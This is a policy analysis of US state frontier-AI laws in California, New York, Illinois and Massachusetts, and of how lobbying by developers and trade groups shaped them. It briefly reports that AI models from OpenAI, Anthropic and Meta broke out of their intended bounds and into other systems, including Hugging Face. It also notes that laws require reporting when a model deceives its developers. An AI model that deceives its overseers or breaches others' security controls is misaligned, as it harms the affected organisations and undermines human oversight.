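One important change to the bill narrowed incident reporting. The earlier text required developers to report the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. The final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning is much less useful. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) linked the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. Developers must still report one category of incident even if it causes no harm: a model deceiving them outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

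The committee's analysis says all these changes were made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't say who asked for each one. The San Francisco Public Press (2026), a nonprofit newspaper, reported that Wiener didn't answer its request for records of his contacts with industry, and that officials in the legislature refused to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that companies must give in their safety frameworks. They still called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. Their objections to the size of the penalty and to the incident rules match two of the cuts.

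Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted more companies from the main duties, which doesn't fit the associations' demands. They wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk rather than the company's size, and argued that small developers could build dangerous models too, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Start-ups and their investors may have asked for the higher threshold, or Wiener may have offered it himself to answer the charge that SB 1047 would have hurt them. The public record doesn't show which.

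GovTech counts OpenAI and Meta among the largest and most vocal opponents of California's SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The law grants part of this request by letting the state's emergency services office accept a federal rule as a substitute if that rule is at least as strict, but it has no such provision for European rules. *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy* quotes Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy work, arguing that the country does best with "clear, nationwide rules".

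Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In its letter of support, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

The San Francisco Public Press found in state records that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill it ended up endorsing. CalMatters explains that California filings, like federal ones, don't have to split spending by bill, so the $200,000 may include lobbying on other bills. According to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending about that much on all their California lobbying in the first half of 2025. CCIA reported $60,000 for the same period. A supporter can therefore spend as much as an opponent, and the totals don't show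 what either asked for.

### How New York gave opponents six more months

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores, who had worked at the software company Palantir and several start-ups, told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies one draft in 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). Some companies replied in detail. He said venture-capital groups in California declined to suggest changes and later spent heavily to stop the bill.

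Bores originally wanted the RAISE Act to require outside audits and protect whistleblowers, but both provisions were dropped before the legislature voted. He told TechCrunch that the industry refused to accept audits (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). He said he dropped the whistleblower rules because he thought New York's labour law already covered them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

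The legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025. Legislators received 79 letters about it, 73 of them in favour. NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, had lobbied against the bill without success, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

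In most states, the lobbying would have ended within weeks of the vote. New York's constitution gives the governor ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But this period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and the constitution sets no deadline for delivery. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a long-standing agreement under which legislators hold a bill until the governor asks for it. For a controversial bill, that can be in the last days of December. Governor Kathy Hochul's ten days began on 9 December, six months after the vote.

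Hochul could then sign the bill, veto it or ask for a chapter amendment. In a chapter amendment, the governor and the sponsors privately agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill with the changes in the new year. No rule obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, but no legislature has yet failed to do so. Hochul has used the method more than any of her predecessors, on about one in seven bills.

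The bill's late delivery to the governor gave opponents extra months to lobby, and the chapter amendment gave them something better to ask for than a veto. They also had to persuade one governor facing re-election instead of majorities in two chambers.

The second bill further delayed the start of the law, from March 2026 to January 2027. The sponsors introduced it on 6 January 2026, the Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

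### The campaign aimed at Hochul

The American Innovators Network announced in June that it would spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork against RAISE and other New York AI bills, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Transformer found in state records that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms by October. One firm, J Strategies, planned to recruit local people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions, social media and community outreach.

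The network also spent more than $100,000 on online advertising. It spent nearly $60,000 on Google advertisements against RAISE, which appeared more than six million times, and $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, which appeared about two million times. Some of the Facebook advertisements offered viewers a ready-made letter to the governor. In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the network also sent text messages to New Yorkers. Gounardes, speaking to the San Francisco Public Press, mocked the messages for exaggerating the harm his bill would do.

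The AI Alliance, a nonprofit that campaigned against New York's AI safety bill with support from universities, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) names the early-stage start-up investor Y Combinator as another backer of the campaign for a veto.

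The large developers lobbied too, but their share is harder to quantify. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Several large technology companies had raised their spending on AI policy in the state since 2023, before Bores circulated his first draft, so RAISE can't have started that trend. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the bill a month earlier, and only Hochul's decision remained. The timing suggests that Anthropic was interested in the negotiations with her, but it may also have been preparing for the 2026 session.

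The contracts and advertisements with known prices total roughly $400,000. By comparison, organisations spent $384.8 million lobbying state and city governments in New York in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026), and companies seeking casino licences were among the biggest spenders. The San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar campaign on both coasts, which is accurate only if it includes Leading the Future, the super PAC that was attacking Bores's run for Congress. Most of that super PAC's money was for races in other states.

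Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 campaign, and both sides helped. In October 2025 Bores co-hosted a dinner in Manhattan with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for her. She then made a fundraising trip to San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC. Some people who spoke to The American Prospect suspected that she had delayed her decision on the bill to collect from both camps. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions" (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

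### The arguments against RAISE

Opponents complained most often about conflicting state rules. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* argued, like Andreessen Horowitz, that Congress should take the lead on interstate commerce in AI, and added that a patchwork of state laws would penalise New York companies trying to sell elsewhere. Both sponsors agreed that one federal law would be better, but Gounardes said Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said the best version of such a law "is one that exists". No state had enacted a frontier AI safety law when the legislature voted in June, so the conflict was still hypothetical. It became more real in September, when Newsom signed SB 53.

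The network's second complaint was about start-ups. RAISE as passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. The network claimed that "every startup will eventually be covered" because this total built up over a company's lifetime. That is a large exaggeration, since few start-ups ever spend that much. Its objection about distilled models, which developers train cheaply to imitate larger ones, was stronger. RAISE covered some that cost as little as $5 million. The sponsors had included them so that companies such as DeepSeek couldn't escape the law, but the rule could also have applied to a small American company that used the same method.

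Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare" and any demonstrated urgency. The American Innovators Network added that the law would duplicate internal safety rules that many developers already followed. Bores replied that the leading companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 but then released models without adequate checks or public safety reports. He argued that a legal minimum would protect careful companies from competitors that took shortcuts.

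Bores has the stronger case on RAISE as the legislature passed it, since that bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no voluntary promise could do that. The objection is stronger against the final law, which the industry's allies made more redundant by making it more like California's. California already required nearly all of the same disclosures from the same companies. According to Lapowsky, repeating them in New York mainly let that state's attorney general punish violations too.

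### Copying California's text

On 9 December, Hochul's office sent the sponsors her first offer, a marked-up text, or redline, that replaced the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word. They had ten days to agree on changes, and Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they did not. The table compares the bill the legislature passed, her first offer and the final law.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's offer, December 2025 | Final law |
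|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in the offer |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Distilled models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
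| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in "detail", and a new oversight office with wider powers than any in California, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

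The San Francisco Public Press was much more critical. It found that the provisions New York borrowed from California match the original text by about 95%, and that the rewrite cut penalties by 90%. The 95% figure applies only to the borrowed provisions. The new office, its funding and the reporting deadline do not come from California. The newspaper also argued that the 72-hour deadline is less useful than the sponsors suggested, because New York also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident, which in most cases covers only events that have already hurt someone.

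Industry reactions were mixed. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The American Innovators Network, which had campaigned for a veto, thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but complained that the law still added to the patchwork.

### Did lobbying weaken the laws?

Gounardes thinks lobbying weakened New York's law. He said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations over the chapter amendment. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) also attribute the weaker law partly to technology companies that pressed their views on Hochul. A serious rival explanation is that Newsom's panel had recommended transparency, and Hochul may simply have wanted New York's law to match California's.

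The panel's advice explains why SB 53 was so different from SB 1047. Wiener had adopted the disclosure approach before the late cuts, and it was close to what Newsom had indicated he would accept. But some of the late cuts went against the panel's advice, so it doesn't explain them. Wiener removed the audits even though the panel had called for independent evaluation, and he kept and raised a threshold based on company size, which the panel had cautioned against. The committee also said he was responding to opponents, so lobbying is the most likely cause of most of the late changes in California. Newsom's veto the year before must have strengthened the opponents' position, since Wiener couldn't risk losing a second bill.

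The reasons for the changes to New York's bill are less clear. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes Hochul as saying, when she signed the bill, that it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In her approval message, she gave another reason, that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Gounardes confirmed that her office had insisted on California's approach.

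Hochul's first offer also went further than at least one of the main lobbying groups had asked. Tech:NYC had said publicly that it wanted RAISE to look more like SB 53, according to The American Prospect, but it had privately told legislators that it preferred some of RAISE's wording, according to Lapowsky's sources. Hochul's offer did not keep that wording, which suggests that she wanted a ready-made text and was not working from Tech:NYC's list.

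But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies had been urging this kind of alignment with California. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that Hochul's proposal removed key provisions the industry opposed. Consistency also can't justify every cut. Different reporting deadlines make compliance harder, but a company does the same work whether the fine is $1 million or $10 million. Hochul could have matched California's duties and kept New York's penalties.

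The two explanations overlap more than either side acknowledges. Companies had already helped weaken SB 53 in California, so when Hochul copied it, she also copied the concessions they had won. Companies would have benefited in New York even if nobody had lobbied her. The order of events also supports an overlap. The same groups had failed to stop RAISE in the legislature in June, when they had no enacted law to propose instead. After Newsom signed SB 53 in September, they could ask for a milder law that a fellow Democratic governor had already defended as a safety measure.

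Lobbying in New York may still have persuaded Hochul to open negotiations with a complete replacement for the bill, or made her less willing to compromise on penalties. One of Lapowsky's sources believed that she was scared of the super PAC, which had released its first advertisement against Bores the same week as her offer. But the source was guessing at her motives, and the negotiations were private. Her fundraising doesn't reveal much about her motives either, because she accepted money from both sides.

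In September 2026, as New York announced the first full-time hire at its new AI oversight office, Hochul said the state might also require a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) notes that she was again following California's lead, this time towards stricter rules. SB 1047, the California bill that companies had helped to defeat two years earlier, would have required the ability to shut a model down.

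## How OpenAI and Anthropic came to back different kinds of state law

California's enactment of SB 53 in September 2025 changed what OpenAI asked of state governments. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, explained the change in May 2026 in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. In his view, California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate frontier AI whatever the industry did, and only "what kind" of rules was undecided, so OpenAI could gain more by shaping their laws than by opposing them.

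Federal preemption, the alternative to state laws, was also failing. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic had to change its position less than OpenAI did, since it had endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. By mid-2026 both companies were asking states to legislate, but they wanted different laws.

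### OpenAI's reverse federalism

Reverse federalism is OpenAI's name for getting large states to pass matching laws that together act as a national standard. It grew out of an earlier letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, in which Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by meeting federal or international standards. Both plans would give OpenAI a single set of rules to follow, but under reverse federalism other states would copy California instead of California deferring to outside standards.

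Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named three elements for states to copy: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, the reporting of serious safety incidents, and independent audits. He described California, New York and Illinois as already aligned on all three. All three states require frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois requires an audit, so a state that copied California's law would lack one of the elements OpenAI recommends.

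Lehane accepted that legislators add provisions to win votes, but warned that too many additions would cause "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that diverts money from safety work. He also warned against "mission creep", meaning states managing national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews of models. He wanted federal experts to do that work because they have access to classified systems. The goal is a federal law that incorporates what the states have agreed on and puts the federal government in charge of testing the most advanced models.

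Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists were particularly successful with governors, because Newsom and Hochul worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict. His account supports the view that lobbying helped weaken New York's law, though lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI.

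### Anthropic's state-by-state escalation

Anthropic and OpenAI both present state laws as a substitute for a missing federal standard, but they differ on what the next state should do. Anthropic backs bills that each add duties to those in earlier state laws.

Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, has argued for state AI laws one bill at a time. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted, he said in May 2026 that the Illinois audit law, SB 315, matched safety testing that leading developers already did voluntarily. He still thought the law mattered because it set a "baseline" for every leading developer. Two months later, the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter bill, and Fernandez wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" while letting innovation continue, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation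 in the country, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

Under this approach, each new law becomes the minimum for the next, whereas Lehane, in his July statement, treats the existing laws as a template to keep to. Anthropic's demands have also grown. It gave SB 1047 only qualified support in 2024, and in 2025 it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates.

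### Illinois and the liability shield

In spring 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited when frontier developers could be sued over "critical harms". These included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property losses of $1 billion or more, and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The bill would have protected only developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

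The reporting condition would have required little new from OpenAI, because California already required it to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. In return, OpenAI would have gained protection against claims of ordinary negligence, so it might not have had to pay damages for a disaster it caused through carelessness but not recklessness.

Anthropic lobbied to change or kill the bill, which Fernandez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and audits of how well those plans worked.

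The two companies ended up supporting the same bill, SB 315. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced it on 13 May, both companies testified for it, and the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Its yearly compliance audits are narrower than the audits of effectiveness that Gizmodo describes in SB 3261. The bill still gave Anthropic an audit requirement, while staying close to the California and New York laws as OpenAI wanted.

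OpenAI's support for the audits surprised Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode and a regular opponent of the company. He told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to match California and New York and leave the audits out. He thought its earlier state lobbying had been "reactive and haphazard", and that Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so he had little reason to flatter it, and his assessment is good evidence that its strategy had changed. The change was also quick, since news of its support for the liability shield was only about a month old.

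### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluations

The Massachusetts proposal is part of a large economic development bill. State Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the AI provisions, which would make large developers hire outside evaluators to test their models for catastrophic risk. No state has required this before.

The amendment that added the evaluations, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require them at least once every 120 days, or at least three times a year. Ryan reports the same interval, while The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* gives it as every four months. Developers would also have to update their own published risk reports at least every 180 days and hire an auditor once a year to check their compliance.

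The evaluators would do much more than an Illinois auditor. They would have access to a developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would say publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report. They could call a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer followed its own framework, although the state could not use that finding to halt development.

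OpenAI objected to the frequency and depth of these reviews. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy and partnerships, told Ryan that Illinois's audits were like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations were like dismantling the engine and putting it back together. The company warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. In August it wrote to legislators asking them to consider the Illinois approach and warning of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS.

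The warning about delay is not very convincing. The amendment schedules evaluations by date and doesn't make a release wait for one, though answering evaluators' questions and giving them access would take staff time. The Massachusetts rules would require more work than those of Illinois alone, but the two don't conflict, and a company could comply with both.

The timetable is a bigger problem. The evaluation duty would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to publish standards for evaluators. Companies might therefore have to hire their first evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified.

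The provisions have not become law. The House passed its version of the bill, which has no rules on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, and the Senate passed its own on 24 July. Six negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, began trying to agree on a final text on 30 July and had not done so by 3 December, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass an agreed version by 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the provisions, which were not in her original proposal, and she is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

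Anthropic's support has gone beyond statements about the bill. In October, Finegold spoke at an Axios event on a stage that carried Anthropic's logo (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). He argued that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards. If Anthropic sponsored the event, as the logo suggests, it helped promote a legislator who was negotiating over a bill it wanted.

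### Google, Meta and the trade associations

Google joined OpenAI in opposing the Massachusetts provisions, according to PYMNTS. Encode sided with Anthropic, as did the Secure AI Project, which sent the negotiators a letter of support.

The trade associations had already opposed or criticised the milder Illinois law. Shaw Local reported that Jeremy Kudon, the executive director of the American Innovators Network, said the audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford lawyers. Kudon also complained that adding audits to California's model would upset the national standard companies were seeking, which was close to the argument OpenAI later made in Massachusetts.

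Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Apple, opposed SB 315 outright. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, argued that the law would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" without setting standards for them, according to SoylentNews. This objection is stronger in Massachusetts, where evaluations could begin within weeks of enactment, than in Illinois, which gave companies and auditors until 2028 to prepare.

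Meta, which had opposed SB 53, and Google both belong to CCIA, which still argues mainly for federal rules. In November 2026 CCIA's state director, Megan Stokes, said that conflicting state laws make compliance costly, hurt start-ups and weaken American competitiveness, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Stokes was also talking about laws on chatbots and on AI in education and therapy, which vary more from state to state than frontier laws do. OpenAI's support for state laws has therefore separated it from the industry's associations and brought it closer to Anthropic.

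### OpenAI's requests in California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The request came after two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the break-in and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

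OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The conduct it wanted monitored closely matches what its own models had just done. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, but Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

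The request would partly reverse Wiener's 2025 concession, under which companies have to report several kinds of incident only if actual harm results. OpenAI now wanted the law to cover dangerous conduct before a model's release. But it asked only ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, which left almost no time to pass an amendment that year.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four other California bills in *The AI policy window is open*. He said OpenAI had not supported some of them before but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also relaxed his earlier warning about additions, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

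All four bills became law:

| Bill | What it does | Who bears most of the duties | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Creates a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks | Assessors | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping from 2029 | Auditors | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires risk assessments, child safety audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot operators, including OpenAI | 10 September |
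| AB 1864 | Requires gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | 30 September |

The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) gives the dates for SB 813 and AB 1405, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) gives the date for AB 1864. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the audit bills and gives the date for SB 1119.

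OpenAI's endorsements probably had little effect on this result. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed two of them on the day OpenAI endorsed them. OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing most of the bills, because only SB 1119 puts heavy duties on the company itself.

OpenAI also had a particular reason to be seen supporting SB 1119. Legislators named the bill after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents are suing the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). In the week before the bill passed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom to influence the legislation, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*.

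Lehane described OpenAI's record generously in his September statement. He wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although Calvin told Politico that it had worked to weaken both laws. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts. The bill there contains both audits and risk evaluations, so this is consistent with OpenAI's opposition to the evaluations, but a reader could easily take it as support for the whole bill.

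OpenAI's position did change with SB 813. In July, Lehane wanted states to stay out of highly technical reviews. In September, he still preferred that the federal government require them, but said California could help set the rules for assessors until Congress acted. His remaining disagreement with Anthropic is over whether a state should require developers to undergo such assessments.

### Hiring for state capitals

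OpenAI has hired three people to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, took charge of the Northeast. She was chief of staff at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, came from Meta to run the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for several cybersecurity companies and the National Governors Association, became head of state cyber defence policy.

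These appointments fit reverse federalism, because a company that wants matching laws in many states needs people who know each region and can't rely only on Democrats. Politico noted in May 2026 that OpenAI would struggle to shape laws across the country without Republicans, and that Lehane's own background was Democratic. MacLellan's experience with governors may also help OpenAI, which has had its best results with them.

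These hires are much more likely than the companies' federal hires to be a response to state legislation, because the jobs are in state policy and Axios links them to a wave of state bills. But frontier safety bills are only part of that wave, and a regional policy head also deals with chatbots and other AI issues, so the hires don't show how many staff OpenAI would need for safety bills alone.

Fernandez speaks for Anthropic on state bills from Illinois to Massachusetts. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, want the same provisions as Anthropic, so the company can add their work to its own. OpenAI has fewer such allies and may need more staff to run a campaign of the same size.

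### Why companies support laws that bind them

Sincere concern, commercial advantage and a wish to prevent stricter laws could each explain why a developer supports regulation.

Both companies are plausibly sincere in their concern about AI risk. Anthropic supports evaluations that could publicly contradict its own claims about risk, and OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after seeing its models break into another company's systems. But OpenAI has often been late to support regulation. According to Gizmodo, it supported SB 53 only once the bill was fairly sure to pass, and it endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had finished work on them. Its support for SB 3444 is also hard to explain as concern about catastrophes, because liability gives companies a reason to prevent catastrophes.

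The commercial explanation is that a company gains when the law makes its competitors do what it already does. Fernandez's description of SB 315 as matching existing practice fits this, as does OpenAI's request on SB 53. By August, OpenAI had already accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research" to improve its safeguards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the same article, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the proposed rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that large companies could absorb compliance costs that start-ups often couldn't.

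The state laws' revenue threshold weakens the moat argument because it exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties, and Lehane has said that national rules should spare start-ups too. Any advantage today would mainly be over other large developers that do less safety work. That advantage would matter more to start-ups if states lowered the threshold.

A wish to prevent stricter laws best explains OpenAI's record, at least until August 2026. In New York, Calvin says, OpenAI pressed Hochul to align the bill with California's law. In Massachusetts, it asked legislators to copy Illinois's law. Both times it recommended an existing law in place of a stricter bill. Its support for audits in Illinois fits less well, unless it expected the state to pass something tougher, such as the bill Anthropic preferred. The August request doesn't fit either, because nobody was about to impose stronger monitoring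 rules in California that month.

This explanation fits Anthropic poorly, since its support for the strictest available bill makes further strict laws more likely. Anthropic's sincerity is much harder to distinguish from self-interest, because a company that believes in outside evaluation will probably arrange it early and then benefit if a law forces competitors to do the same.

Some evidence could distinguish between these motives. Companies' private letters and suggested amendments would show whether they asked for weaker texts while praising a bill in public. Estimates of each company's compliance costs would also help. If Anthropic supported a duty that it didn't yet meet and that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation for its support.

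The 2027 legislative sessions offer a fairly good test of OpenAI's motives. If the Massachusetts provisions lapse in January, the company will face less pressure from stricter state bills. If it then finds a sponsor for its SB 53 amendments and lobbies for them early in California's session, that would suggest it wants the rules for their own sake or for a competitive advantage. If it drops them, its support in 2026 will look more like a response to the threat of stricter laws and to bad publicity.

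## What enacted laws require of company policy and compliance staff

When SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the disclosures whose wording company policy teams had argued over in Sacramento became regular work for staff. Someone now has to find out from researchers, security engineers and product managers what the company actually does, then write it down in a form the lawyers will let it publish.

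### The work under SB 53

SB 53 puts its duties on the company, which decides how to divide the work, but the required contents of each document suggest who has to write it. The table is based on Mondaq's summary of the law, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, and, for notices to employees, on CSIS.

| Duty | What the company produces | Staff likely to do most of the work | Main readers |
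|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | An account of its risk thresholds, safeguards, security and internal decision-making | Safety researchers, security engineers and lawyers | The public |
| Transparency report | A report on each new or substantially changed model; large developers add risk assessments and results | Model testers and product staff | The public |
| Incident reporting | Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | Security staff and lawyers | State officials |
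| Risks of internal use | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from models the company uses itself | Safety researchers | State officials |
| Whistleblower protection | Workplace notices and a yearly written notice | Personnel staff and employment lawyers | Employees |

The framework probably takes the most work because the risk assessments in the transparency reports have to follow it. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Loosening an internal safety rule can therefore require a public justification, and policy staff need to hear about the change early enough to prepare it.

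Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they give outsiders access to a model, so compliance becomes part of the launch schedule. Much of the report is easy to write, including the release date, the languages the model handles and a way to contact the developer. The risk assessments take far more work, and a late one could delay a product.

Outsiders can't easily check the other documents. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't use a records request to find out what a company has reported. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted in 2025 that catching a company breaking its own safety rules would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. If so, the notices to employees may be important even though they cost little.

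### What New York and Illinois add

From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A developer covered by both laws will probably build one process around the shorter deadline. The developer will need people on call who can decide whether an event meets the legal definition of a safety incident before engineers fully understand what happened. Staff will also have to prepare regular disclosure statements for New York and Illinois.

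The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, should change how staff write the frameworks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that several developers make commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording, because the state can fine a company for breaking a specific promise. But an auditor needs specific promises and evidence that the company kept them, such as test results and records of who approved a release. The Center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

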